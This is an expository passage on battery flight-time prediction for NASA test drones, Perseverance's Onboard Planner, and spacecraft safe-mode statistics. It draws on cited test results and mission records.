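So the alarm's errors were mostly on the safe side, but they shortened the flying time. Most of the early alarms missed the three-minute limit only slightly. The alarm performed worst in the last eight runs, when the batteries had lost close to 20 percent of their capacity, the point at which the manufacturer recommended replacing them. The team decided to measure each battery's capacity again after every ten recharges. The resistance was still uncertain, because the chargers at the flying site couldn't draw enough current to measure it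 well.

The small number of late alarms is encouraging but not conclusive. Even if the alarm came late in one flight out of eight, there would be about a 5 percent chance of at most one late alarm in 36 runs. The charge estimates are also probably somewhat more accurate than they would be on new flights, because the team had adjusted the resistance values using recordings from the chamber.

The ground tests also exposed problems that a simulation alone would have missed. The first runs used less power than real flight. When the team raised the propeller speed to match, the motors began to overheat because a stationary airplane gets less cooling air. The onboard software also gave different charge estimates from the laboratory version of the same code, because current readings were taken one step out of sequence and an unfinished temperature correction was still switched on. Until the team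 fixed these errors, the onboard estimates were a third more conservative.

### The Edge 540 in flight

In flight, gusts and imperfect trim made the airplane use more power than the model predicted, so alarms came late. To correct for this, the team raised the airspeed in the drag calculation by 9 percent. The power needed to overcome air resistance rises roughly with the cube of speed, so this change could increase the predicted power by as much as 30 percent. The change probably also contributed to the early alarms on the ground, where there were no gusts.

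*Flight Tests of a Remaining Flying Time Prediction System* (Hogge, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2017) describes flights that all followed the same timed series of airspeeds. One alarm signaled the pilot to start landing when the software predicted two minutes remaining. A second sounded when the charge fell to the level needed for two aborted landings. In half the flights, the pilot switched on a bank of resistors by remote control. The software received no signal of this and had to detect the extra drain from its effect on the current.

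No forecast can include a fault that hasn't started yet. In an example from the 2015 ground tests, resistors came on at five minutes. The software overestimated the remaining time before that, then quickly corrected itself. In the 2018 version of the example, the software underestimated the remaining time even before the fault. This extra caution gave some protection against a small enough unpredicted fault.

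In *Remaining Flying Time Prediction Implementing Battery Prognostics Framework for Electric UAV's*, Kulkarni, Hogge and Quach put the typical error in the predicted time at up to 20 percent either way. They allowed no overestimates but accepted predictions up to 40 percent too short. With 10 minutes left, any prediction between 6 and 10 minutes would pass. The paper covers around ten flights, half the team's minimum for a test, and gives no count of late and early alarms.

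These tests are good evidence that the method works for a known aircraft flying a familiar route. They are weaker evidence that it works with a new payload, or in a search where the pilot keeps changing course, because the forecast depends on knowing the future load. The resistors imitated only one kind of fault, a steady extra drain. A failing battery cell could reduce the available energy while the current leaving the battery still matched the current reaching the motors, so comparing the two currents would not detect it. The tests also evaluated the alarm's timing, not whether a pilot eager to finish a job would obey it.

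### Octocopters in warm and cool weather

The load is easier to predict for multirotors, because more than 90 percent of the thrust holds the drone up. The power needed to hover rises with weight to the power of 1.5, so 10 percent more weight takes about 15 percent more power. For the octocopter tests, the software modeled the load as hovering power for as long as the route would take at the planned ground speed.

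Hogge and colleagues flew two octocopters, named Cerf and Aragog, that weighed between 9 and 13 kg. They set the minimum charge at 20 percent to avoid low charges, where the battery models' calculations became unstable, and to reduce battery wear. The Edge 540's minimum was instead based on the maneuvers needed to land.

The researchers tested the circuit model against one based on battery chemistry. For each flight, they compared each model's energy estimate at landing with the value from the rested battery. The errors below are in percentage points.

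| Flights | Circuit model: standard deviation | Largest error | Chemistry model: standard deviation | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerf, 7 flights | 5.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| Aragog, 5 short flights | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Aragog, all 16 flights | 8.7 | 31.6 | 10.7 | 32.2 |

The researchers summarize the accuracy as within 10 to 15 percent, but the largest errors exceed the 20 percent reserve. They suspect these errors came from draining the batteries past the point where the voltage starts to fall steeply. If so, the gauge was least reliable at low charge, when the pilot needed it most, which is a good reason to land earlier.

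The results also depended on tuning. When the researchers replayed the same 16 flights with more random variation in the models and no averaging of the output, the circuit model's largest error fell from 31.6 points to 11.2. They had adjusted the models to match particular flights, including one of those 16. They had also set the starting charge higher than the laboratory measurements so that the simulated battery wouldn't run out before the real drone landed. The errors therefore measure how well the adjusted models fit these flights, and predictions for a new drone could be less accurate.

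The chemistry model was meant to represent the battery more accurately, but some of its equations divided by numbers that could come close to zero. The researchers concluded that the simpler circuit model might be ready for use in a reliable system, but that the chemistry model needed more work.

Both models tended to predict too high a voltage on days below about 21°C, because the researchers had fitted them to batteries discharged at room temperature. The chemistry model had this error even though its equations included temperature. The team used different correction factors for warm and cool days, but the predicted voltage still started too high on one flight at 19°C, because its correction came from a day at 30°C. The tests didn't include severe cold, so they give little idea of how the software would perform in freezing weather.

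The wind was moderate too. Project rules allowed flights only in wind up to 7.7 meters per second, with gusts up to 10.3, and the team cut short one flight that exceeded the limit. Cerf drew high currents more often on a day with wind of about 6 meters per second than on a day with half as much wind, but the range of predicted flying times was similar. In one Cerf flight that the researchers examined closely, very high and very low currents occurred more often than they would in a bell curve. A reserve based on a bell curve could therefore be too small for the strongest gusts, though short bursts partly average out over a whole flight.

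### Newer work on wind, cold and wear

Researchers have since studied these conditions separately, though in simulation or on the bench. For wind, *Battery-Aware Predictive Trajectory Planning and Control for Multirotors Under Disturbances* (2026) simulates a 1.8 kg drone on a 640-meter route through three patches of disturbed air. Because motors lose performance as the battery drains, a drone can have energy left but too little thrust for strong wind. A simple count of the remaining energy would miss this problem, so the planner tests possible paths in a combined simulation of the drone, its motors and its battery.

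Low temperature raises a battery's resistance and reduces the charge it can deliver. *A Framework for Discharge Time Prediction of Energy Storage Units* (2026) reports that removing the temperature correction from a model increased the error in predicted running time more than removing the aging correction did. But the data came from a single smartphone discharge, and a drone draws far more current and warms its battery as it flies. In one of NASA's summer flights, the battery warmed from 31 to 43°C.

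*Machine Learning-Based Battery State-of-health Prediction for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Predictive Maintenance* (2026) describes aging tests in which researchers repeatedly charged and discharged small drone batteries until a cell failed or the capacity fell to 80 percent. Each discharge imitated a flight of 5 to 15 minutes, with takeoff, steady flight and landing, and the weight varied between tests. The researchers measured the capacity after every ten simulated flights and trained a program on the results to predict capacity. If such predictions worked on batteries in regular use, operators could take them out of service less often for slow discharge tests.

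*Nested Power Models for Multirotor Propulsion* (2026) points out that a model can forecast total energy accurately and still handle short changes in power incorrectly. Those changes matter most when the battery is nearly empty, because a brief burst of current can then cause a brownout.

Some planning software ignores all these effects. *Multi-Objective Task Scheduling for Vehicle–UAV Synchronous Cooperative Distribution Network Inspection* (2026) schedules drones that inspect power lines, using an energy model that leaves out strong gusts, temperature changes, differences in payload and battery aging. The paper warns that its charge figures are for comparing schedules and don't predict how long a real drone can fly. An operator using such a schedule would still need a separate onboard forecast based on the drone's actual battery and that day's weather.

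## Operational record: Perseverance's Onboard Planner

On October 5, 2023, Perseverance began using its Onboard Planner to schedule its own activities, naps and heating. People on Earth had scheduled all of these in advance for earlier Mars rovers, and for Perseverance during its first two and a half years. People still choose the activities and set the energy limits. By September 2025, the planner had controlled the rover for 656 sols.

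### What fixed timetables cost

The old method used a master sequence, a list of commands that woke the rover, started each activity at a set time and put the rover back to sleep. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) reports that planners relied on very cautious estimates to protect the battery and to avoid using equipment that was too cold. On Curiosity, activities used an average of 28 percent less than planned.

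The spare time in a fixed timetable adds up over a sol. If three activities in a row each usually take 45 minutes but might take an hour, the timetable keeps the rover awake for three hours. Starting each activity as soon as the last one ends usually cuts that to two and a quarter hours. For the imaginary rover described earlier, this would save about 190 Wh. The activities can also share one margin, because all three will rarely run late on the same sol.

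Heating also wasted energy. Perseverance has to warm its motors before it moves them, and under the old method, planners based the heating time on worst-case temperatures. If the motors warmed up sooner than predicted, the heaters used energy to keep them warm until the scheduled start. If they warmed up later, the activity failed. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) reports eight such failures between sols 142 and 777.

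### How the rover builds its schedule

The operations team now sends the rover a list of activities instead of a timetable. For each activity, the list gives a priority, a range of allowed start times, the expected duration and energy use, any equipment to heat, and any activities that must come first. Operators also set the minimum and handover states of charge and mark each activity as mandatory or optional (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). Optional activities run only if there is time and energy to spare.

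The planner starts from the rover's current estimate of its charge and projects the charge forward along a timeline. On another timeline, it adds up the power in use at each moment, which has a separate limit. The planner rules out any start time that would make an activity break a limit on any timeline.

The planner then places the activities one by one in order of priority. It finds a time that works for each activity without considering what later ones will need, and it doesn't go back to move anything. This greedy algorithm can miss a schedule that would fit in more work, but it needs little computation, which matters because Perseverance's main processor runs at only 133 MHz and handles about 90 software tasks. In the first year, making a schedule took six seconds on average.

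The planner makes a new schedule when a plan begins, when the rover wakes up, and when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. It also makes one about once an hour while the rover is awake. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report between 5 and 55 schedules per sol, averaging about 16.

Suppose the imaginary rover starts another sol at 80 percent charge, with a minimum of 30 percent and a handover level of 80. Its mandatory activities, including a drive, need 4 hours awake, and some optional weather observations would add 1.5 hours. After 5.5 hours awake, the rover would end the sol at about 74 percent, below the handover level, so the planner leaves the observations out. Then the drive ends 45 minutes early, and the planner makes a new schedule. With the observations included, the rover would now be awake for 4.75 hours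 and end the sol at 82 percent, so they fit.

A separate program, the plan controller, starts and stops the activities. It runs about once a second, because activities should start within a couple of seconds of their scheduled times and a full schedule can take tens of seconds to make. If the rover is idle and a later activity is ready, the controller starts it early. If an activity isn't ready at its scheduled time, the controller delays it. If the delay gets too long, the controller vetoes the activity, and the planner tries to fit it in later.

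These delays saved a day's work on sol 1250, near the coldest time of the year. The joints of the robotic arm took almost 30 minutes longer to warm up than the team expected from its models or past experience. Under a fixed timetable, the arm would have tried to move too soon and stopped with a fault. Instead the rover waited, and both the arm work and a later drive went ahead. Verma and colleagues estimate that this avoided two planning cycles of recovery work.

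The planner's schedules are often not the most efficient. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* that experienced operators may wrongly expect the rover to choose times that need less heating. About nine times out of ten, an activity starts as early as operators have allowed, even if waiting for a warmer hour would use less energy. The team therefore built a tool that narrows the allowed times before the plan goes to Mars.

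### Three ways to check the charge

When the planner schedules an activity, it also has to schedule the time the rover must be awake for it. In the design figures, the rover takes 10 minutes to shut down, has to sleep for at least 20, and takes 5 to wake up, so it has to stay awake through any gap between activities shorter than 35 minutes. The energy an activity requires therefore depends on when the planner schedules it.

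*Scheduling with Complex Consumptive Resources for a Planetary Rover* compares three ways to handle this. Suppose the imaginary rover finishes its last activity at noon and the planner tries to add a 30-minute activity that starts between 12:00 and 12:35. Staying awake uses 250 Wh an hour more than sleeping, and the rover has 200 Wh to spare above its minimum.

| Method | What it checks | Result in the example |
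|---|---|---|
| Max Duration | The longest time awake that any start in the range could need | Assumes 65 minutes and 271 Wh, so it rejects the whole range |
| Linear | The exact set of start times that the charge allows | Finds that 200 Wh covers 48 minutes, so it accepts any start up to 12:18 |
| Probe | Only the time nearest the preferred start | Accepts a preferred start of 12:10 but rejects 12:30, without trying 12:18 |

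All three methods are sound, meaning they never accept a start time that would take the forecast charge below the minimum. They differ in how much work they fit in. Only Linear is complete, meaning it finds every start time that would work.

The researchers tested each method on typical plans of 20 to 40 activities, with different amounts of starting charge. Max Duration generally scheduled the fewest activities. It was also the slowest, because it rejected so many options that it had to keep searching. When each method added a single activity to the same partial schedule, Linear did slightly better than Probe. Over whole schedules the two performed about equally well, because a greedy planner that schedules one long activity may then lack the energy for several short ones.

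JPL chose Probe, which took about half as long as Linear to produce a schedule and was simpler to write and test. The choice suits a rover that can wake up and shut down quickly. When the researchers increased the wake-up time to 30 minutes and the shutdown time to 60, Linear's advantage grew.

Soundness here applies only to the forecast, so the rover also needs protection that doesn't depend on the planner.

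### What the planner may not do

Perseverance already had several layers of software to guard against mistakes in commands from Earth. Engineers put the planner on top of these layers, so that the same checks would apply to its mistakes. Some checks stop two activities from using the same equipment at once. Fault monitors track power draw, battery charge and temperatures. Gaines describes other monitors, for battery charge and planning errors, that engineers added for the new system. These act as runtime monitors, though they help less if they rely on the planner's own charge estimate.

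The planner has no control over communication windows, the times reserved for contact with Earth or an orbiter. Its requests to put the rover to sleep or wake it go through the same program as commands from the ground, and that program checks that sleep won't interfere with a window. This makes it hard for a planning error to cut off the link people would need to correct the error.

The planner can only start command sequences that people have prepared, and cannot run a motor or a camera directly. It determines when a drive starts, but the route comes from human drivers or the navigation software. On two drives in December 2025, the route came from a generative AI model and engineers checked it before the rover drove, according to Mars Daily's *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim*.

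The operations team narrows the possible outcomes further by planning only one version of each sol. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that planners don't have time to prepare alternatives, so the rover won't drill a rock on a day meant for driving. Having fewer possible outcomes also made plans easier to check. The team had first thought of simulating many ways a sol could go before approving a plan, but it now simulates the most likely one and relies on the rover's other protections if events turn out differently.

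Some of the planner's abilities have never been used on Mars. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) lists several that the team left switched off because the benefit didn't justify the testing and preparation, including one that would have let activities expand to fill spare time. When the team decides how long a drive can last, it keeps the forecast battery charge above 40 percent, and command sequences can stop the drive if the actual charge falls too low.

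### Testing before the handover

Work on the planner began in 2016, but JPL did most of the testing after Perseverance had landed. By then the test team had about 500 sols of real plans, with records of how long activities took and how cold the equipment got. It converted many of these plans to the new format and ran them in simulation. With this data available, the team dropped its intended formal Monte Carlo testing, which runs a simulation many times with random variations. Reich and Chien say that such testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. Real plans are a good guide to ordinary sols, but random variations might have exposed rare combinations of conditions that the rover hadn't yet met.

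Most tests targeted one ability at a time. In an example from Parjan and Gaines, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. The tester made A fail partway through. The planner correctly dropped C and still ran D and E, which came later and didn't depend on C succeeding. Drives depend on earlier activities in a similar way, and a single failure shouldn't cancel the rest of the sol.

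Engineers tested the planner in four setups. The simplest ran only the planner's code against a simulated rover. The second, used for most of the formal tests, ran all of the flight software on ordinary computers, several times faster than real time. The third added the real flight computer, and the last was a nearly identical rover on Earth. Reich and Chien count 182 test cases and 59 problem reports. Heating caused several of the critical problems. The planner had to predict how long equipment would take to warm up, combine heating for neighboring activities, and keep track of heaters that ran while the main computer was asleep.

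The planner's first trials on Mars took place between May and July 2023. In the first, it controlled the rover for about half an hour, using dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added communication windows, sleep and heating. In the third, the planner ran a full sol of real work. The team then rehearsed two days of operations with a rover on Earth, and more than 150 staff members attended training.

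Managers also agreed on reasons to go back to the old method. One was planning shifts running too long for several days in a row. Another was trouble with heating, and the team would probably switch back at the slightest sign of it. For about the first six months, a specialist in the onboard planner joined the people who prepared plans and reviewed results.

At first, the planner could shift activities in time but not reorder them. This saved energy mainly for later sols. A second release let the planner reorder activities and add optional ones, so it could use the saved energy on the same sol. All the abilities operators wanted were available by May 2024.

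### Two years of use

As of September 25, 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, according to Chien. It had made 10,688 schedules and run 11,864 activities that people requested, while the rover drove 17.4 km and collected eight rock cores. About 700 sols had passed since October 2023, so the planner was in control for roughly 94 percent of them. The team still uses the old method during solar conjunction, software updates and safe mode. No fault in the planner has forced the team back to the old method for normal planning.

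According to Gaines, five anomaly reports in the first year involved flaws in the planner's software, and the rover lost an activity in two of those cases. In one, the planner failed to schedule an activity, though its software was only part of the cause. In the other, a plan was started in an unusual way, by radio through an orbiter, which exposed a flaw that made the rover reject the whole file. Both times, the team could use the planner again in the next planning cycle.

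By March 2025, Waldram had counted 25 anomaly reports related to the new system, including its ground software and procedures, out of 159 for the whole mission. Six of the 25 involved failed activities, and more than half of those six came from heating. Automatic tools for preparing the heating data still needed manual review, which left room for human error.

The planner could drop a heated activity that had a narrow range of start times. If heating took longer than predicted, the activity could no longer start in time. The ground software now finds heated activities with less than 15 minutes of flexibility and adds a placeholder activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, to wake the rover and start the heaters sooner. This protects the activity but restores some of the wasted time that the planner was meant to remove.

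In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols starting at sol 1319, Chien found that 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 percent to the rover's other activities. Planners leave optional activities out of the ground energy forecast and often use them for work that the forecast has no room for. If nearly all of them run anyway, the forecast still underestimates the available energy.

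### Forecast and measured savings

Shortly before the planner entered service, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (2023) predicted that the planner could reduce energy use by up to 20 percent and that the rover could complete campaigns of driving and close-up rock study in up to 25 percent fewer days.

Verma and colleagues report that the planner saved about 10 percent of the generator's total output in the first year by reducing idle time awake and heating. For the imaginary rover, that would be about 250 Wh per sol, enough for another hour awake. Essential electronics, survival heating and communication always require some of the generator's output. The saving was more than 20 percent of the rest, which planners can use as they choose. Whether the planner met the forecast depends on whether the forecast was a percentage of total output or of this remainder.

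However, the rover used only about half of the savings. The other half, about 5 percent of the generator's output, came when the battery was nearly full, so the planner kept the computer awake to avoid overcharging it. This wasted more than twice the energy the rover used for all its driving in the same period. Parjan and Gaines had reported in the first months that 20 percent of the savings went to waste, and they expected the rover to use more of the savings after the second release.

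The planner responds to the rover's actual charge, but people on the ground still decide how much work to send, using a forecast that underestimates the charge, so energy goes unused. The lowest charge the rover reached all year was more than 12 percent above the minimum the team allowed, a difference that would have powered almost two hours of driving. Of 45 three-sol weekend plans, 35 ended with the battery above 90 percent and only one ended below 80. Hazelrig and colleagues add that the mission was using three different models of the rover's power and had not reconciled them. These figures run only to September 2024, a few months after the second release was complete, so the waste may have fallen since.

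The planner's benefits were clearest when faults interrupted the rover's work, as happened on sols 942 and 947 while it was collecting a rock sample. Each time, the planner put the rover to sleep and saved about 1,000 Wh compared with a fixed timetable, which would have kept the rover awake and its heaters on for the canceled steps. Over the following weekend, the rover finished the sample and still had enough energy to drive more than 300 meters. Verma and colleagues estimate that the old method would have needed a sol of recharging and three more weekday planning cycles to get that far.

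Drives also started earlier and ran later, which added nearly 800 meters in the first year and as much as 75 meters to a single drive. Most of that year was poor for long drives because rough terrain forced the team to guide the rover by hand for two months. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance set a record of 411.7 meters in one sol on June 19, 2025. The team had planned for that drive to start as soon as the motors were warm and continue as late as possible.

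Nobody has shown whether campaigns actually took 25 percent fewer days. Perseverance is a single rover, and JPL did not alternate between the two methods to compare them. The terrain, season, generator's age and driving software all changed after October 2023, and the team that handles driving, the arm and sampling lost 25 people between September 2024 and December 2025. Verma and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to work out what the rover would have done under the old method, because one extra drive can change every plan that follows. The energy saving is easier to estimate because engineers can calculate how much energy the avoided heating and idle time would have used, though the result still depends on how cautious the old-style plan would have been.

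Nearly all of this evidence comes from people at JPL who built, tested or operated the planner. They had reasons to present it favorably, and Chien calls it "overwhelmingly successful". But they also reported the wasted energy, the unreconciled power models and the lost activities, which makes the favorable figures more believable.

The record is stronger evidence that the planner gets useful work done than that it can stay within a hard energy limit. In the first year the charge never came close to the minimum, so the rover seldom or never needed its low-battery protections. If operators start using the spare charge, as they plan to, the accuracy of the charge estimate and the fault monitors will matter more.

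### Curiosity's smaller changes

JPL considered an onboard scheduler while designing Curiosity but left it out. Engineers have since gained some of the same benefits through smaller changes, which JPL announced in August 2025.

Curiosity can now do some of its tasks at the same time, as well as going to sleep as soon as they are done. In 2021, engineers began to study whether it could safely send data to an orbiter while driving, moving its arm or taking pictures, and it has now sent data during all three on Mars. If the imaginary rover transmitted for 30 minutes during a drive instead of afterward, it would save up to 125 Wh. Doing two things at once also draws more power, so engineers have to check each combination against the battery's power limit.

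JPL gave no total for the energy these changes have saved. The early nap needs much less testing than a full planner because the software makes only one new decision, whether to end the day's activity. If it made that decision too soon, the rover would do less work but have more charge for the next plan.

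## Mission statistics: how safe mode works and how often it is used

Perseverance seldom or never needed its low-battery protections in the planner's first year. Other spacecraft have gone into safe mode hundreds of times, for low power and many other reasons. Engineers have collected records of 240 of these events, which show how often spacecraft need help from the ground and how long recovery takes.

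### What safe mode has to guarantee

Low voltage, extreme temperatures, computer faults and long radio silence can trigger safe mode. According to JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*, engineers programmed Cassini, a Saturn orbiter, to enter safe mode whenever it detected a condition that needed action from people on the ground. The software doesn't have to identify the cause, which people may find only later. A draft of NASA's *Fault Management Handbook* (2012) describes safe mode as a change of goal, from collecting data to preserving the spacecraft.

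JPL's 1995 guideline sets three requirements, in order of priority: the hardware must be safe, the spacecraft must be able to receive commands and, with some exceptions, it must be able to transmit. Receiving ranks above transmitting because engineers can repair a spacecraft only by sending it commands, and they may be able to do so even if it is silent.

According to Morgan, the spacecraft usually cancels its current commands, switches off instruments and other nonessential equipment, and turns to a direction that keeps its temperature safe. It also switches to a low-gain antenna, which carries data slowly but has a wide beam, so it works even when the spacecraft isn't pointing accurately at Earth.

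If a loss of power shuts down the main computer, the power system has to act before safe mode can start. Morgan gives the example of a short circuit in one of Cassini's three generators. The power system would isolate all three, switch off nonessential equipment, and turn the computer and other essential equipment back on once the voltage recovered. The computer would then reconnect the two working generators and start safe mode.

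Another trigger guards against losing contact with Earth. A timer counts down, usually over several days, and every command from Earth restarts it. If it reached zero on Cassini, the spacecraft would enter safe mode and wait 15 hours for a command. It would then try different antennas and radio parts, waiting five to seven hours after each change. If none of them worked, it would switch to its backup computer and start again. The countdown works like a watchdog timer, except that people have to keep restarting it.

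### False alarms and late alarms

A monitor compares a measurement with a threshold, but measurements are occasionally wrong, so many monitors react only after several bad readings in a row. This rule is called a persistence filter. If a voltage sensor reports once a second and gives a wrong reading at random one time in 1,000, a monitor that reacts to a single bad reading would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A monitor that needs three in a row would raise one about once in 32 years, and would detect a real fault only two seconds later than the first monitor.

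The filter doesn't help if the sensor breaks and every reading is wrong. JPL's guideline therefore calls for a second, independent detection if a faulty sensor could set off a drastic response, such as an irreversible switch to backup hardware.

A longer wait is dangerous when a fault develops quickly. NASA's handbook defines the time to criticality as the time a fault takes to make the loss of a mission objective unavoidable. Detection, decision and response must all fit within that time. If a fault drains 600 W from a battery with 300 Wh left, the battery will be empty in half an hour. Onboard software can stop the drain in time, but a warning to Earth and a reply can take 45 minutes. Setting the alarm to go off at 600 Wh remaining would allow an hour, but it would also go off more often during normal work.

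A small fault can be more dangerous than a large one. According to the handbook, a large propellant leak is easy to notice, but a small one can continue undetected until too little propellant is left. A small unplanned load could drain a battery in the same way.

Engineers can accept some false alarms because JPL's guideline requires that an unnecessary fault response not endanger the spacecraft, at least outside critical events such as landings. The response does take up working time. Operators can also adjust the alarm thresholds during the mission. To help them, the guideline recommends that the spacecraft report how close each monitor has come to raising an alarm.

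### Keeping responses in order

One fault can set off several monitors, and their responses could interfere with each other. JPL's designs assume only one fault happens at a time. According to Morgan, the software treats any further alarms during a response as symptoms of the first fault. A subsystem such as the radio handles its own faults if it can without affecting the rest of the spacecraft. Some monitors have longer persistence filters so that others can act first.

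Where possible, responses begin with the mildest action and become more severe only if it fails. Most also disable themselves after their last step, so a false alarm can't keep triggering them forever. The response to lost contact is the exception and continues until a command arrives.

The spacecraft's behavior is easier to predict if engineers assume only one fault at a time, but unrelated faults can occur together. Under the guideline, surviving such combinations is a goal but not a requirement. The guideline also doesn't require automatic protection against operator mistakes or design errors, though engineers may add it.

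After safe mode, the spacecraft doesn't resume its canceled work on its own. To help people diagnose the fault, it records data before, during and after its response.

### When stopping is not safe

A spacecraft can't stop and wait for help during a landing or during orbit insertion, the maneuver that puts it into orbit around a planet. If it misses orbit insertion, it may fly past the planet with no second chance. Under JPL's guideline, completing these events therefore takes priority over the spacecraft's safety until they are over. Engineers may disable some monitors beforehand so that a false alarm can't interrupt the event. If a fault response must interrupt a critical sequence of commands, the sequence continues automatically when the response ends.

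According to Tech Briefs, Curiosity also had backup landing software called Second Chance, which used the spacecraft's second computer to track the landing and take control if the main software or computer failed. Earlier Mars landers, starting with Mars Pathfinder, had only one flight computer, so engineers designed their landings to tolerate a reset.

NASA's handbook allows safe mode for spacecraft in free flight and for surface vehicles, whether parked or driving. For aircraft in cruise, it instead calls for stable flight and reliable navigation. In this respect, a flying drone is therefore more like a landing spacecraft than a parked rover.

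### A low battery at Mars

Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, a NASA spacecraft that reached Mars in 2006, entered safe mode on February 15, 2018, after it sensed an unexpectedly low battery voltage. The orbiter has solar panels, but it relies on two nickel-hydrogen batteries when it passes through Mars's shadow on each orbit. It uses the batteries together and normally keeps them at almost the same charge.

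According to JPL's *Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter Mission Status Report* (2018), the orbiter then stopped its science observations and its relay service for the two NASA rovers working on Mars at the time. It stayed in contact with Earth and kept its power and temperature stable. The voltage returned to normal, but engineers kept this work paused while they monitored the orbiter continuously, studied the batteries and looked for more ways to manage them. Project manager Dan Johnston expected the relay service to resume in about a week, with science observations to follow.

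The team brought the orbiter out of safe mode on February 23, eight days after its voltage dropped, and planned to restore full service over the following days. The spacecraft had protected itself without human help, and much of the delay came from people making sure it could safely resume operations.

### 240 events on 21 spacecraft

Travis Imken and colleagues at JPL published their analysis of the 240 events in 2018. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) explains that the records came from JPL, two other NASA centers and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They cover 21 spacecraft, starting with Galileo, a Jupiter orbiter launched in 1989. For each event, the researchers looked for the date, the cause and a timeline of the recovery.

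They described the results with a Weibull distribution, a curve that engineers often use for the time until something fails. The probability that the next safe mode has happened by time t is

1 − e^(−(t/θ)^β)

The scale θ stretches the curve over a longer or shorter time, and the shape β determines whether the event becomes more or less likely as time passes. The researchers fitted one curve to the time between safe modes and another to the recovery time.

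| | Time between safe modes | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 228 days | 59 hours |
| Shape | 0.87 | 1.14 |
| Average | 245 days | 56 hours |
| Half are shorter than | 149 days | 43 hours |
| Share within a set time | 80 percent within 400 days | 71.5 percent within 72 hours |

The fitted shape for the time between safe modes is below 1, so the daily risk of another safe mode falls as time passes since the last one, from about 0.58 percent after 10 days to 0.37 percent after 300. For recovery time the shape is above 1, which means that a spacecraft's chance of recovering in a given hour rises the longer it has been in safe mode, from about 1.5 percent after 12 hours to 2.0 percent after 72.

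The falling risk could come from differences between spacecraft, even if no individual spacecraft becomes more reliable. A spacecraft that has gone 300 days without a safe mode is more likely to be one that rarely has them. The average gap between safe modes was 186 days for one Mars mission and 276 days for a mission with electric engines. Cassini had two safe modes in its first six years at Saturn, while a spacecraft with the overall average gap would have had about nine.

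Recovery times fit a combination of two curves better than a single curve. About 95 percent of recoveries belong to a group that averages two days, and the other 5 percent cluster around nine days. Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's 2018 recovery would belong to the slower group.

The records are incomplete. *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari and Lightsey, 2018) has about 180 usable gaps between safe mode events and only about 120 usable recovery times. Pujari and Lightsey consider most of the recovery times overestimates because few records gave exact times. The estimated average gap may be too short because the fit leaves out the time between a spacecraft's last safe mode and the end of its mission.

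Pujari and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model to predict each gap from details such as the spacecraft's size, destination and mission stage. Its typical error on events left out of training was about 263 days, longer than the average gap. The data can help a team decide how much time to set aside for safe modes over a whole mission, but they are little help in predicting the next one.

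The data set sorts causes into environment, hardware, operations, software and unknown, with no category for low energy. A failing battery might count as hardware, and a plan that used too much power might count as operations, so the data set can't show how often energy shortages cause safe modes. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Chien and colleagues, 2020) names problems with determining and controlling where a spacecraft points as a major cause.

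### What waiting for people costs

An outage lasts from the start of safe mode until the spacecraft resumes normal operations. During that time, people have to discover the problem, investigate it and send a correction, and the signals take time to travel. Pujari and colleagues simulated these outages for a proposed Mars orbiter on a six-year mission. They assumed the team would contact the orbiter every three days and need 12 hours to restore normal operations.

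| Part of the outage | Time |
|---|---|
| Discovery at the next contact | 36 hours on average, 72 at most |
| Investigation and correction | 56 hours on average |
| Restoring normal operations | 12 hours |
| Signal travel to Mars and back | 45 minutes at most |

The table uses the average recovery time from the records as the time for investigation and correction. If that time starts when people discover the problem, as the simulation's totals suggest, an average outage lasts about 104 hours, or a little over four days. Signal travel time is less than 1 percent of that, unless the team needs several exchanges. With daily contact, the average wait for discovery would fall to 12 hours and the average outage to about 80 hours. More frequent contact would require more staff and more time on the large antennas that space missions share.

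A four-day outage every 245 days takes up a little under 2 percent of a mission. Outages vary, so a cautious team would plan for more. In 99.7 percent of the simulated missions, safe modes took up no more than 3.7 percent of the time, or about 82 days in six years.

Amini and colleagues, citing the same data set, report that safe modes block 4 percent of normal operations. This figure is close to the simulation's near-worst case and about twice its average. They estimate that onboard planning and diagnosis could avoid about half of all safe modes and save a week per year. With the simulation's average, the saving would be about three days. Some of these researchers develop such software, and they were urging NASA to encourage its use. They also point out that some faults interrupt work without causing a safe mode, so the total time lost to faults is higher.

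An outage does more harm if it overlaps a key event. During Cassini's second safe mode at Saturn, engineers doubted that the spacecraft could resume full operations before a planned flyby of the moon Titan. Cassini had 53 more Titan flybys planned, but a mission with only one would lose its main opportunity by missing it.

Safe mode is especially disruptive for spacecraft with electric engines because these engines push gently for weeks or months, and safe mode usually turns them off. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019) uses the Weibull fit to estimate a 60 percent chance of a safe mode within 200 days. On a one-year flight to Venus with the engine always on, two interruptions are more likely than none.

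Mission designers can choose a route that still reaches its destination after an interruption in thrust, much as a drone pilot keeps an energy reserve. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) plans for at most one interruption, which covers about 90 percent of the possible cases in its example mission.

### Events missing from the count

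The data set contains little information about rovers. It covers Curiosity and the Phoenix lander only during their flights to Mars and leaves out the rover Spirit, so it includes none of the energy shortages or failed shutdowns that these machines had on the surface.

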